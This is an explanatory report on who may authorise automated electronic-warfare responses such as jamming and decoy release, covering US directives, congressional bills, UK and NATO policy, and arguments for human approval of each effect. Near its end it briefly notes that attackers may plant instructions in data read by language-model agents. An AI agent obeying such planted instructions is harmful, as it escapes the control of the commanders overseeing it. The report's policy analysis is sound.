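# Human authority over automated electronic-warfare responses

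## Electronic warfare and the difference between a label and an effect

Electronic warfare (EW) is the military use of the electromagnetic spectrum to sense, protect and attack. The spectrum is the range of frequencies that carries radio, radar, infrared and visible light. Armed forces need it to communicate, navigate, find targets and guide weapons, so each side has reason to listen to the other's signals and interfere with them.

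The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2020) divides electronic warfare into three parts. Electronic warfare support means finding and cataloguing the emissions of friendly and enemy forces. Electronic protection means keeping the spectrum usable for one's own side. Electronic attack means using electromagnetic energy to degrade or deny an enemy's use of the spectrum. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Electromagnetic Spectrum Operations* (2020), a US military doctrine publication, keeps these three parts under the newer name "electromagnetic warfare" and extends "attack" to include lasers, high-power microwaves and missiles that home on a radar. The electronic-warfare equipment that ships and aircraft carry to defend themselves mostly uses milder forms of attack, namely jamming, deception and decoys.

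Machines already do much of the work in electronic warfare because there are many signals and sometimes little warning. People still disagree about who may start a response that has effects outside the ship or aircraft, and whether a machine's output may start it directly.

### One unknown signal, five steps

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a military transport aircraft with a crew on board is flying along a coast near a conflict. Its radar warning receiver, a passive sensor that detects radar signals but transmits nothing, picks up an unexpected signal. The source of the signal, called the emitter, could be the radar of a missile battery, a friendly warship, or a fishing boat trying to find the harbour. The case then has five steps.

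1. **Detect.** The receiver separates the signal from everything else on the air and measures it. In EMSOPEDIA's *Cognitive EW*, an entry in an online reference work on the spectrum, Daniela Pistoia and Francesco Chirico call this step far from trivial and costly in computation, because the environment is so dense. Civilian and military users increasingly transmit in the same or neighbouring bands, as the Joint Chiefs of Staff note.

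2. **Classify.** Software compares the measurements with a library of known emitters that specialists prepared before the mission, and returns a probable identity.

3. **Propose a response.** The software or a crew member picks something to do about it. In a traditional jammer the identity from step two works as a key that looks up a prepared programme in a second library, so a wrong identity brings a wrong programme with it.

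4. **Authorise it.** A person permits the response, or a rule that a person set earlier does.

5. **Carry it out.** The aircraft releases a decoy, transmits, or turns.

Classification is the most obvious use for AI in electronic warfare. Many radars resemble one another, and modern multifunction radars vary their pulses so much that they fit badly into fixed categories. A model that learns from examples might cope better than a lookup table. Pistoia and Chirico cite a public contest run in 2017 by IBM and the SETI Institute, which searches for signals from extraterrestrial life. The best entries classified simulated radio-telescope signals, including some very faint ones, with nearly 95% accuracy. Pistoia and Chirico also give reasons not to assume the same accuracy in a cockpit. A battlefield lacks the nearly steady background of a telescope, and an aircraft needs its answer almost immediately.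 A threat may also appear only briefly, whereas an astronomer can wait for a signal to persist. They think the main obstacle is getting enough training data. The contest result also doesn't show what share of the alarms in a real cockpit would be false, which depends heavily on how rare real threats are.

EMSOPEDIA describes the traditional jammer in four steps: detect, identify, select and execute. This description omits authorisation but is complete as an account of the engineering, since the equipment works without it. People add authorisation to the chain, and they can add it in more than one place, for one release or for a whole flight.

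Through the third step, the crew of the transport aircraft may have only a line on a display identifying the signal as probably a missile battery's radar, and perhaps a suggested response. The statement about the signal is an advisory label, which starts no action by itself. If it is wrong, the crew are misinformed for a while but may still correct the error using a chart, a radio call or a second sensor. An effect begins when something happens outside the system, such as a decoy leaving the aircraft or a jammer transmitting. It is an automatic effect if the system's output starts that action without a person approving that instance.

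The same classifier, with the same mistakes, can produce only a label or trigger an automatic effect, depending on what someone has connected to its output. Inspecting the algorithm may not reveal which. Haigh and Andrusenko, in *Cognitive electronic warfare*, separate "situation assessment" (understanding what is out there) from "decision making" (choosing what to do), and note that electronic protection and electronic attack differ, from an AI standpoint, only in their objectives. The same decision software could adjust the aircraft's own radio or disturb someone else's receiver, and the two have very different consequences for the person on the other end.

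### Decoys, jamming and moving out of the way

The crew's possible responses fall into three families, and an error costs something different in each.

Decoys are objects that an aircraft releases to draw a missile or a radar away from itself. Chaff reflects radar energy, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff count it as a passive form of electronic attack. Flares burn hot to attract heat-seeking missiles. A decoy acts mainly near the aircraft, but nobody can recall it and the aircraft carries a limited number, so a release against a fishing boat leaves fewer for the missile battery further on. Some devices are harder to classify. Symetrics Industries' *AN/ALE-47 CMDS*, a manufacturer's brochure for a common aircraft dispenser, lists payloads that include expendable jammers, which are released like decoys but transmit.

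The Joint Chiefs define jamming as the deliberate radiation or reflection of energy to prevent or reduce an enemy's effective use of the spectrum. Deception sends false signals for an opponent to receive. Both may also affect others in range that use the same band, so the doctrine includes instructions for planners to guard against electromagnetic "friendly fire". The physical effect is easy to reverse, because the interference ends when the crew switch off the transmitter, but this does not undo what people did in the meantime while looking at a blank screen or a false position.

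The mildest responses change what the aircraft itself does. The crew can turn away from the signal or transmit less. *Electronic Warfare*, an overview from the engineering body IEEE, describes emission control as limiting the time and power of transmissions so that an opponent is less likely to intercept them. An automatic turn or radar shutdown still counts as an automatic effect, because it happens outside the electronic-warfare system. It affects the aircraft's own side almost entirely, and the crew can usually undo it. The drawback is lost time, or a radar that is off when the crew need it.

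The reason for an electronic-warfare response is a poor guide to how far its effects extend. When a crew jams a missile's radar to protect itself, the doctrine calls this defensive electronic attack, which the Joint Chiefs warn is often mistaken for electronic protection. The term "self-protection" describes only why the crew is jamming, and the jamming still sends a signal into a shared spectrum.

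### Four functions, each automated to its own degree

A single rating may not capture how automated a system is, although an older scale by the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank encouraged people to expect one. It had ten levels, from a computer that offers no help to one that acts on its own and ignores the human. At one of the middle levels, the computer suggests an action and performs it if the person approves. At the next level up, it gives the person a limited time to veto the action before going ahead. The practical difference between these neighbouring levels is large, because if the person does not respond, the computer acts only at the higher level.

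In *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) kept the idea of levels but split the work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and implementing it. Designers can automate each function to a different degree, so a single number cannot describe a system's level of automation. On the transport aircraft, the receiver may gather signals without help and software may rank the likely identities, but the crew alone chooses the response. The dispenser may then run the release automatically.

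Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, doubt that schemes like this one predict how people and machines will perform together, and question whether such schemes help anyone design or run a highly automated system. That is a good reason not to base forecasts on the scheme, but it still works as a way to record who does what, as the modes of a real decoy dispenser show.

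More than 30 countries use the AN/ALE-47. Symetrics Industries described the system's three main modes by who analyses the threat, who selects the response and who consents to release. The table below arranges that description by the five steps. The first and last rows are the same in every mode, except for what the crew see with their own eyes.

| Step | Function in the 2000 scheme | Manual | Semi-automatic | Automatic |
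|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Acquiring information | Sensors, crew | Sensors | Sensors |
| Classify | Analysing information | Crew | System | System |
| Propose | Selecting a decision | Crew, from preset programmes | System | System |
| Authorise | None of its own | Crew | Crew | No one for that release |
| Carry out | Implementing the decision | Dispenser | Dispenser | Dispenser |

Even in the brochure's "manual" mode, the crew only pick a preset programme, and the dispenser runs it. In automatic mode, a person has selected the mode, perhaps an hour earlier, and nobody approves the particular release. The brochure's entry for this mode has the system itself "consents to release", although a dispenser cannot consent. The 2000 scheme has no separate place for permission for a particular release, which lies between selecting and implementing.

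The names of the modes are no more reliable than the brochure's verb. The US Army's manual for the CH-47 transport helicopter, *TM 1-1520-240-10*, lists a semi-automatic and an automatic setting for the same dispenser, with identical descriptions. In both, decoys go out when the missile detector reports a threat, "without operator action". According to the manual, the dispenser's central processor also does the same thing in either mode. It takes the detector's data, works out a response and sends the command to fire. Perhaps the two settings coincide because the missile detector is the only sensor that feeds the dispenser on this helicopter. A pilot who had learned the modes from the brochure would wrongly expect to be asked first. Anyone who wants to know whether a person approves each effect has to look at the particular installation.

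BAE Systems' *ALE-47 Airborne Countermeasures Dispenser System*, a current sales page, also claims that the automatic response "maximizes protection". That claim doesn't address the consequences of a mistaken release.

### In, on and out of the loop

Public argument about military automation uses a different vocabulary, that of the "loop", which comes from the debate on robotic weapons. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) cites the campaign group Human Rights Watch, which in 2012 defined a human-in-the-loop weapon as one that selects targets and delivers force only on a human command. Human Rights Watch describes a human-on-the-loop weapon as one that acts under the oversight of an operator who can override it. A human-out-of-the-loop weapon acts without any human input.

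Directive 3000.09, the US Defense Department's main policy on the subject, makes much the same division under different names. The Congressional Research Service (2026) matches semi-autonomous weapons to "in the loop", human-supervised ones to "on the loop" and fully autonomous ones to "out of the loop". It adds that the categories depend on the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets and have little to do with how advanced the technology is. An elaborate neural network that only writes labels on a screen leaves the crew in the loop, whereas a simple detector wired to a flare dispenser may not.

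On the transport aircraft, the brochure's semi-automatic mode puts the crew in the loop. Automatic mode is harder to classify. The first decoy is released before anyone has read the warning, so the crew can only prevent later releases. Their ability to watch the dispenser and switch it off still seems to put them on the loop. Human Rights Watch counted a weapon as fully autonomous if a human is nominally on the loop but the supervision is too limited to matter. By that test, the same dispenser could fall into different categories depending on how much warning time the crew has.

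These terms are still unsettled. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* says people routinely conflate the categories. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the directive to be updated within 90 days and reviewed every year after that.

### What a system can do and what it may do

All of these schemes depend on separating capability, which is what the equipment can do, from authority, which is what somebody has permitted it to do at that time and place. The jammer on the transport aircraft is capable of transmitting, and the dispenser is capable of firing on its own. The helicopter manual describes a switch that blocks the missile detector's input to the dispenser. When the switch is set to inhibit, the detector and the flares are still on board, but a detection can no longer start a release.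 The Joint Chiefs' procedures apply the same separation to whole units, which must request authorisation to use the spectrum even if they own a working transmitter.

Opinions differ on how much authority the machine should have. One view is that a person must consent to each effect before it begins, which this report calls approval per effect. A second is that commanders may authorise a defined class of automatic effects in advance, within stated limits (advance authorisation). The most permissive view is that the system should be able to compose or alter its responses during the mission from what it has just observed, partly because, as Haigh and Andrusenko argue, the decisions have to come faster than humans can make them.

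The choice between them depends on four disputed questions. Does a person have time to approve a response, and would that person catch the machine's errors? Is an error rate that is tolerable for labels also tolerable for automatic effects? Can a mechanism on the aircraft keep the system within its permissions after the link to command is lost? How much harm does a mistaken electronic effect do?

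## Who may authorise an electronic attack today

Two sets of US rules affect whether the transport aircraft may jam the unknown radar. Under one, commanders decide whether a particular unit may jam in a particular operation. Under the other, officials at the Department of Defense decide much earlier whether anyone may develop and issue a jammer that can start jamming by itself. Using any jammer requires the commander's permission, even if a crew member operates it by hand, whereas the officials' review depends mainly on how much the system does without an operator.

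### From the commander to the crew

Permission for an electronic attack depends first on the rules of engagement, which are orders from higher authorities on when and to what extent military units may use force. These rules can allow electronic attack generally, confine it to self-defence or reserve it for a higher headquarters. Within these rules, US joint doctrine gives control authority for electronic attack to the joint force commander, who leads all the services' units in an operation. The commander can keep this authority or delegate it to a subordinate, who then decides which units may jam, when and against what. The authority is held at a high level because a pilot cannot tell from the cockpit whether a friendly ship over the horizon is using the same frequency band.

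The commander's staff also keeps a joint restricted frequency list, which sets out what friendly jammers must avoid at a given time and place. The list has three categories:

- **Taboo** frequencies matter so much to the friendly side that its forces must never jam them deliberately. International distress channels are the usual example.
- **Protected** frequencies carry friendly traffic for a particular operation, and the restriction lasts as long as the operation needs it.
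- **Guarded** frequencies belong to the enemy, and friendly intelligence staff are listening to them. A commander may still order jamming, after weighing the gain against the information that the listeners would lose.

The guarded category shows why a classifier's correct identification of an emitter is not enough to permit jamming. A friendly listening post may have studied the radar on the transport crew's display for weeks, and nothing in the signal would reveal this. The list also protects only what somebody thought to put on it, and a fishing boat's radar may not be there.

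US forces use the code phrase "cease buzzer" to stop jamming that hurts friendly forces or endangers civilians. The order works only if somebody notices the interference, traces it to a friendly jammer and reaches the operator. A drone that has lost its link cannot receive the order, so any limit on that drone must already be on board.

This procedure suits a planned jamming mission, but an incoming missile leaves no time for it, so crews generally take off already authorised to defend themselves. The CH-47 helicopter's automatic decoy release would make little sense otherwise. How far this advance authorisation for self-protection should extend remains an open question.

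### What makes a system an autonomous weapon

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) is the current public version of Directive 3000.09 and replaced the 2012 version, which then-Deputy Secretary Ashton Carter issued. Recent documents refer to a "Secretary of War" because, as the Congressional Research Service explains, the department has used "Department of War" as a secondary name since September 2025.

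Under the 2023 directive, an autonomous weapon system is one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A system that meets this definition is autonomous even if an operator supervises it and can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected.

A particular flight of enemy aircraft is a "specific target group", but a general class of target, such as one model of tank, is not. An operator who sets a jammer to respond to one known missile battery has therefore selected the target. If the operator sets it to respond to any radar of that battery's type, the operator has selected only a class, and a jammer that then picks out individual radars looks like an autonomous weapon. A jammer authorised in advance will therefore often count as an autonomous weapon,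 however narrow the authorised class.

The directive's scope is less clear. It covers non-lethal and non-kinetic force, meaning force that does not work by impact or blast, so it can cover jammers. But it excludes unarmed platforms, and its glossary does not define "unarmed". A transport aircraft with decoys and a jammer but no guns might be unarmed in the ordinary sense and still carry equipment that attacks radars. The 2012 version excluded only unarmed platforms without a crew, but the 2023 version also excludes crewed ones, so it is now unclear whether the directive covers such an aircraft.

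### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

Both versions require designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Neither defines "appropriate", as Liang (2026) also points out in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The requirement names commanders as well as operators, and a commander can exercise judgement hours before an effect by deciding whether and where to allow an automatic mode. It therefore does not require a person to approve each effect.

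More specific duties accompany the phrase. A system must complete an engagement within a time frame, area and other limits that match what the commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or obtain more input. Its controls must clearly show which actions are the operator's and which are the system's. The CH-47 dispenser's mode names illustrate the kind of confusion this rule should prevent. Operators must also have clear procedures for switching functions on and off. These duties read more naturally as conditions on advance authorisation than as a ban on it.

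### Which systems avoid the senior review

Under DoD Directive 3000.09, three senior officials must by default approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. The Under Secretary of Defense for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both approvals. The third official is the Under Secretary for research before development and the Under Secretary for acquisition before fielding. The 2012 and 2023 versions of the directive both exempt several kinds of system, but the exemptions changed in ways that matter for jammers.

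| Provision | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on an engagement | Time | Time, geographic area and other constraints |
| Supervised defence exempt from senior review | Crewed installations and platforms; the system may not select people as targets | Adds networked defence and the defence of deployed uncrewed vehicles; materiel targets only |
| Lost communications | Semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms may not select new targets | No separate rule |
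| Non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel | Exempt, with "some forms of electronic attack" as the example | Exempt, with no example |
| Waiver for urgent need | Cannot cover the legal review | No such exception in the waiver clause, although a separate clause still requires legal reviews |

An exempt system skips only the two panels. It must still meet the human-judgement requirement and undergo testing and legal review. Under the 2023 version, officials should also record why it is exempt, once before development and once before fielding.

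**Supervised defence.** The first relevant exemption covers systems that defend a crewed platform or installation against attacks that leave little time or arrive in large numbers. The targets must be materiel (equipment rather than people), and an operator must supervise the system. A system counts as supervised only if its design lets the operator intervene and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". Whether supervision is adequate therefore depends on the engagement's effect. On the transport aircraft, the crew can probably prevent unacceptable damage by switching off the dispenser after one mistaken flare. But several seconds of jamming across a band that an air-traffic radar uses might cause unacceptable damage before the same crew could switch it off.

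The 2012 rule on lost communications applied only to semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms. If the link failed, the weapon was not allowed to select and engage targets that an authorised human operator had not already selected. The rule did not restrict jammers that the department had accepted as autonomous from the start.

The 2023 version has no such sentence, but another rule keeps part of the protection. A semi-autonomous weapon is exempt from senior review only if it has no mode in which the department intends it to work autonomously. A drone designed to start choosing its own targets when the link drops has such a mode, so it needs either senior review or another exemption. This could still be an obstacle for a missile-carrying drone, but the exemption for non-lethal force may cover a drone that only jams.

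### The exemption for non-lethal, non-kinetic force

This is the most permissive clause for electronic warfare. It covers autonomous weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel targets. Unlike the defence exemption, it does not require an operator to supervise the system or the system to be defending anything. A jammer that accompanies bombers into enemy airspace and chooses which radars to disrupt could qualify.

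The 2012 phrase "some forms of electronic attack" shows that its drafters expected at least part of the field to fit. The word "some" makes sense because electronic attack includes radar-homing missiles, which are kinetic and potentially lethal. The example may have been removed in 2023 to tidy the text, or because of doubt about whether jamming belongs there. The rest of the 2023 directive favours the first explanation. Its scope still includes non-kinetic force, and officials using its flow chart need only determine whether the weapon applies solely non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel.

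However, the clause also requires the use to accord with Directive 3000.03E, the department's policy on non-lethal weapons. The department defines these as weapons explicitly designed and primarily used to incapacitate people or materiel while minimising deaths, permanent injury and unwanted damage. A jammer fits this definition only partly. It incapacitates equipment, and its physical effect is reversible, but it is designed to blind a radar, often so that something more destructive can get past, and sparing lives may not be part of the aim. The directive may therefore not cover ordinary electronic warfare at all.

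If it does not, the cross-reference can mean either that ordinary jamming is exempt and the condition has no effect, or that only jammers officials have classed as non-lethal weapons are exempt. The 2012 example supports the first reading, because it would have been odd to cite electronic attack as an example of something the clause excluded, but this is an inference from wording the department has since deleted. A programme office relying on the exemption would be wise to get written confirmation of which reading applies.

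The exemption also depends on the kind of force used, while other rules cover the consequences. "Non-lethal" describes the jamming signal, and people could still be hurt as a result of the jamming. Whether jamming counts as an "attack" in law is a separate question.

### Systems that change after approval

Under the 2023 directive, an approved autonomous weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, targets, environment or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially. A jammer that was exempt from senior review has no approval to renew, so changes to it are subject only to the testing regime, which calls for additional tests when operating states are new or revised.

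The directive does not settle whether a new response that a jammer composes during flight is a change to the system, which calls for tests, or the ordinary working of a system that has already been tested. A ban on untested changes would ground most adaptive systems, but treating new responses as ordinary operation would let a system move well away from the behaviour that testers saw.

Wood and Hamilton (2026), in *Winning by the Rules*, describe a similar difficulty for weapons that rely on machine learning. Commanders have good reason to want models retrained on current data from the theatre. But small changes in the data or training can shift a model's behaviour in ways that are hard to trace, and testing may take longer than the developer needs to produce the next version. Wood and Hamilton would keep the reviews but start them earlier, placing legal and operational advisers inside defence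 firms so that review runs alongside development. The advisers would serve at the company's discretion. This could work for planned updates, but it would help less with a response that the system generates in flight.

### The revision that President Trump ordered

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Secretary of War on 5 June to revise Directive 3000.09 by 3 September. No revision had appeared publicly by early December, and Wood and Hamilton, writing on 23 September, still treated the existing review as current. The 2023 version therefore remains the public rule, although the department may have an unpublished draft.

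The memorandum gives some idea of the direction. It calls for faster adoption of AI, the removal of "unnecessary barriers", and systems that respect the chain of command and "operational authorities". It also requires AI systems to be controllable, meaning that their operation and outcomes can be monitored and corrective action taken as needed. A person can monitor and correct an automatic jammer without having approved each transmission. If that definition carried over into the directive, it would be compatible with advance authorisation and would give little support to anyone who wants approval of each effect.

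In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) objected to the haste. He worried about a revision that would speed up fielding, compress testing or curtail commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement over force, and he asked what the department would do to limit the risks. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* described a "relatively obscure" policy document that had moved to the centre of an argument in Washington.

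### Whether advice can be part of a weapon

Part of that argument concerns software that does not itself fire a weapon. CSIS, a Washington think tank, wants the government to treat a software-run kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to acting against it, as a weapon system in its own right. That would mean changing the definition of a lethal autonomous weapon and updating regulation, doctrine and training to match. In Just Security, Noah Tan argues that the Pentagon's definitions need an update but that an overhaul would go too far.

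The House Armed Services Committee has moved some way towards the broader approach. The committee's defence bill would direct the Pentagon to extend Directive 3000.09 to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Lawmakers were concerned about AI that generates target lists or operational plans. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, another think tank, called the extension a "big change".

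The existing directive covers some advisory software. Its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes systems that identify possible targets, draw an operator's attention to them or rank those already selected, provided the operator still controls selection. A classifier built into a jammer can therefore fall under the directive even if it only outputs labels. A separate headquarters program that recommends which radars to jam tomorrow probably does not, because the directive applies only to weapon systems and leaves the definition of that term to the department's dictionary.

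One reason to include the headquarters program is that its recommendation may settle the outcome. A planner given two hundred proposed targets and an hour to check them may approve the list without much independent judgement. However, a definition broad enough to cover every tool that influences targeting could also cover the transport aircraft's radar warning receiver. Each update to the receiver's library of emitters might then have to wait for a weapons review, and an out-of-date library would cause the receiver to mislabel emitters. A rule based on what a tool's output can start, and on whether a person has a realistic chance to reject that output first, would be harder to write but would match the risk more closely.

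### What Congress has proposed

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its version of the annual defence bill on 10 June 2026. The bill would put "appropriate levels of human judgment" and the existing senior review into law, and would spell out more of what the phrase involves. According to Liang, systems would have to allow human supervision, let people intervene in or end an operation, and have fail-safe mechanisms for manual control. They would also have to provide monitoring data to those in charge and record the data and logic behind target selection.

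None of this requires a person to approve each effect, and the committee also urged the department to "maximize uses" of the new technology. For electronic warfare, the record-keeping might matter most. If a jammer reacts to a fishing boat, investigators would want to know what the receiver measured, which identity the software assigned and which permission allowed the transmission. The committee also proposed a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This could provide a count of how often systems in service react to the wrong signal, which public debate about automatic responses mostly lacks. The repository's value would depend on whether the final law covered jammers and whether crews reported mistakes that did no visible harm.

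The Pentagon's operational test office would have to verify that the systems work against opponents who adapt. Liang notes that the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, so the office may struggle to do this.

The House bill tells the Pentagon to consider many of the same issues when it updates its policy, but leaves more of the decisions to the department. The House passed it by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July, according to *Defense Readout* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. The Senate failed to open debate on its own version on 14 July and had not returned to it by mid-November, when committee staff were negotiating a compromise. Both bills expire if Congress does not enact a final text before 3 January 2027.

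### Delay as a risk in counter-drone approvals

While the directive was pending, Hegseth signed a memorandum on 28 September 2026 that changed the approval process for counter-drone systems, many of which work by jamming a drone's radio link or navigation. A spokesperson for the military's counter-drone task force said it "will not accept a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*).

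Under the memorandum, commanders are to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. If tests indicate low or manageable risk, officials are to issue interim or conditional approvals while the longer paperwork continues. Legal reviews of counter-drone weapons should take about ten days once the reviewers have the information they need. Anyone who refuses a request must give a signed explanation, which goes to the task force. If an authority has not answered within 30 days, the requester must notify the Secretary's office.

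The reasoning behind this is sound. A refusal looks safe to the official who signs it, but a base without a working jammer can lose people to a drone, and officials who weigh only the harm from jamming will refuse too often. The new procedure may overcorrect, however. Officials must justify a refusal in writing to someone more senior, which gives those who are unsure a personal reason to approve. Much then depends on how strictly they interpret "manageable", especially near airports and other places where many people share the spectrum.

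The memorandum also supports Project Spectrum Strike, a program of the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the armed forces. The project's AI-driven software is meant to coordinate, authorise and deconflict the US government's use of radio frequencies, so it automates part of the permission process. Its task is to clear frequencies, not to decide that a particular drone is hostile and order a jammer to transmit. But if the software clears a frequency because its data omit a civilian user, the operator who receives a valid approval may have no reason to suspect a problem.

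The memorandum leaves existing policies on operational use unchanged, according to the St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, apparently a reprint of the department's announcement. A base may therefore get its jammer sooner but still need the same permission to switch it on. Hegseth later issued a corrected copy of the memorandum, as Vincent (2026) reported on 10 November in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*.

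### How other governments put the same requirement

The UK Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy statement, *Ambitious, safe, responsible*, requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. The phrase is about as flexible as the American "appropriate levels", but the ministry explains more fully what could satisfy it. People may supervise the system in real time or control it by setting its operating limits beforehand. The British statement thus explicitly accepts that advance authorisation can be a form of human control, which the American directive only implies.

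NATO's principles for the responsible use of AI, which its members adopted in 2021, are more general. They call for appropriate interaction between people and machines, and for the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. They leave each member to decide who may authorise jamming.

Countries are not close to agreeing on binding international rules for autonomous weapons. Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) reports that more than 120 countries negotiated in Geneva in November. Nearly 100 of them wanted legally binding rules soon, while the United States, Israel and Russia were among those opposed. Because the process requires unanimity, the meeting ended with two more years to draft proposals, which may be voluntary. The International Committee of the Red Cross has asked for a ban on using autonomous weapons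 against people and for a rule confining them to military objectives. The ban would hardly affect a jammer aimed at a radar, but the rule could matter more, since an automatic jammer that mistakes a fishing boat for a missile battery has acted against a civilian object.

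## The case for a person approving every effect

The US directive, the British policy statement and the Senate's bill do not require a person to approve each electronic effect. Some writers on military command would require this, while still letting AI do most of the work. On the transport aircraft, software could do everything up to preparing the jammer, but a crew member would have to start the transmission. The crew would have to approve again to jam a second emitter, or to jam the same one an hour later.

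The case for having a person approve every effect rests on separate arguments about responsibility, context and escalation, and one may apply to an effect when the others do not. For instance, a flare released over open water is unlikely to escalate a conflict, but someone should still be able to account for it.

### Who answers for a mistake

Suppose the aircraft jams the fishing boat's radar in fog and the boat runs aground. If a crew member approved the transmission, investigators can find out who it was, what the display showed and whether a careful person would have refused. If the jammer started automatically, nobody decided to jam that particular boat, so investigators have to question the specialists who compiled the emitter library, the engineers who built the classifier, the commander who allowed the automatic mode and the pilot who left it on.

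*Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) describes how authority spreads across designers, commanders and operators as systems become more autonomous, making outcomes harder to attribute to anyone. It is one of a series of essays from the National Defense University (NDU), a US military university, that give their authors' own views. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) adds that opaque and unpredictable systems make it difficult to hold either operators or developers to account. *Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare, Part 2* (Murray, Annett and Giordano, 2026) makes the strongest claim, that handing the decision itself to a machine would gain speed but sacrifice accountability for force, which it calls "an unacceptable exchange".

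Someone can be accountable without having approved the particular effect. Craig Martell, then the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told The Washington Times (2024) that someone would always be accountable, but that he no longer thought it possible to have a human in the loop for every autonomous decision. A commander who orders an automatic mode can answer for that order. When a person must approve each effect, investigators can also compare the decision about a particular signal with the evidence available at the time. This is useful only if the person had a real chance to decide. It is easy to blame a pilot who had two seconds and one line of text, even though the pilot had little chance to prevent the mistake.

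### What the receiver cannot measure

The crew may know things that are not in the signal. They may have heard on the radio that a friendly warship arrived that morning, or they may see a fishing fleet from the window.

Such facts can also change an object's legal status. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross, distinguishes objects that are military by nature, such as military radars and warships, from civilian objects that become military objectives because of how someone uses them. Recognising the second kind depends on cues that a generalised target profile handles badly. For example, a harbour radar could start passing aircraft positions to a missile battery without any change in its signal, so a better classifier would not help detect the new use.

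*Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (2022) makes the broader claim that, in the military cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, AI cannot reliably replace people in understanding the strategic environment. This claim supports human control of strategic decisions more than it supports human approval of a response to one familiar radar.

Who approves also matters, since a pilot may have no more information than the software about a friendly listening post. Staff can load some context into the aircraft beforehand, such as the list of restricted frequencies, and software can check it faster than a pilot can. The case for human approval is therefore strongest when the approver has heard about facts that emerged after take-off or that nobody thought to record.

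### Time to hold back

Before any fighting has started, the shore battery's crew may take jamming for the start of an attack and switch on more radars, which the aircraft's system could then treat as new threats. If both sides have automated their responses, this exchange could repeat several times before an officer on either side knows about it. Requiring a person's approval interrupts the sequence on at least one side and gives the aircrew a chance to turn away or call headquarters.

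Annett (2026), in *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power*, credits human-in-the-loop control with legal clarity and control over escalation when a decision commits a side to a course of action. The White House already applies this reasoning to nuclear weapons. DiNapoli notes that it prohibits agencies from using AI to remove the human from actions critical to a president's decision to start or end the use of these weapons. The comparison is limited because nuclear decisions are much rarer than jamming decisions and the stakes are far higher.

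Delay can also escalate a conflict. If the crew wait for approval and a missile destroys the aircraft, their deaths may provoke a larger response than the jamming would have. The escalation argument for requiring approval is most persuasive for jamming outside open hostilities, and it gives little reason to delay a flare when a missile is already in the air.

### How far its supporters would go

Murray and colleagues keep decision authority "a wholly human function". They write about cognitive warfare, the contest over how people and institutions perceive events and make decisions, but their model has a clear counterpart in electronic warfare. Machines observe, interpret and execute at their own speed under human direction, and a person directly controls the decision.

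In *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, Annett and Giordano (2025) draw a distinction close to the one between a label and an effect. They would give systems more latitude to classify sensor data, but require immediate human evaluation and approval for designating and engaging targets. They accept that this causes delay, but argue that the delay allows better judgment because only people can assess proportionality and the risk to bystanders.

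Later NDU essays are more flexible. Annett wants human control to tighten or loosen as the tempo and the risk of escalation change. The second part of Annett and Giordano's *Losing the Loop* (2026) allows higher autonomy, with safeguards, in time-sensitive operations, which would surely include an aircraft under missile attack. The essays therefore support having a person decide whether to jam the coastal radar more clearly than requiring a person's consent to release flares.

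In *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making*, Braga, Barbieri and colleagues (2026) describe an AI agent (software that can plan, consult databases and use other tools) for Brazil's three armed forces. When a new emitter appears, the agent may recommend electronic countermeasures, but it may not carry out "kinetic or offensive actions" by itself.

Braga and colleagues don't say whether jamming a radar to protect an aircraft is offensive, but the rest of their design suggests that a person would have to approve it. In their air-defence example, a person must authorise any effect beforehand, and at the tactical level any action that affects weapon systems stays under direct human control. They are cautious because agents built on language models accumulate errors over long sequences of actions, and because an attacker may be able to plant instructions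 in the data that an agent reads. The architecture is still a concept without a prototype.

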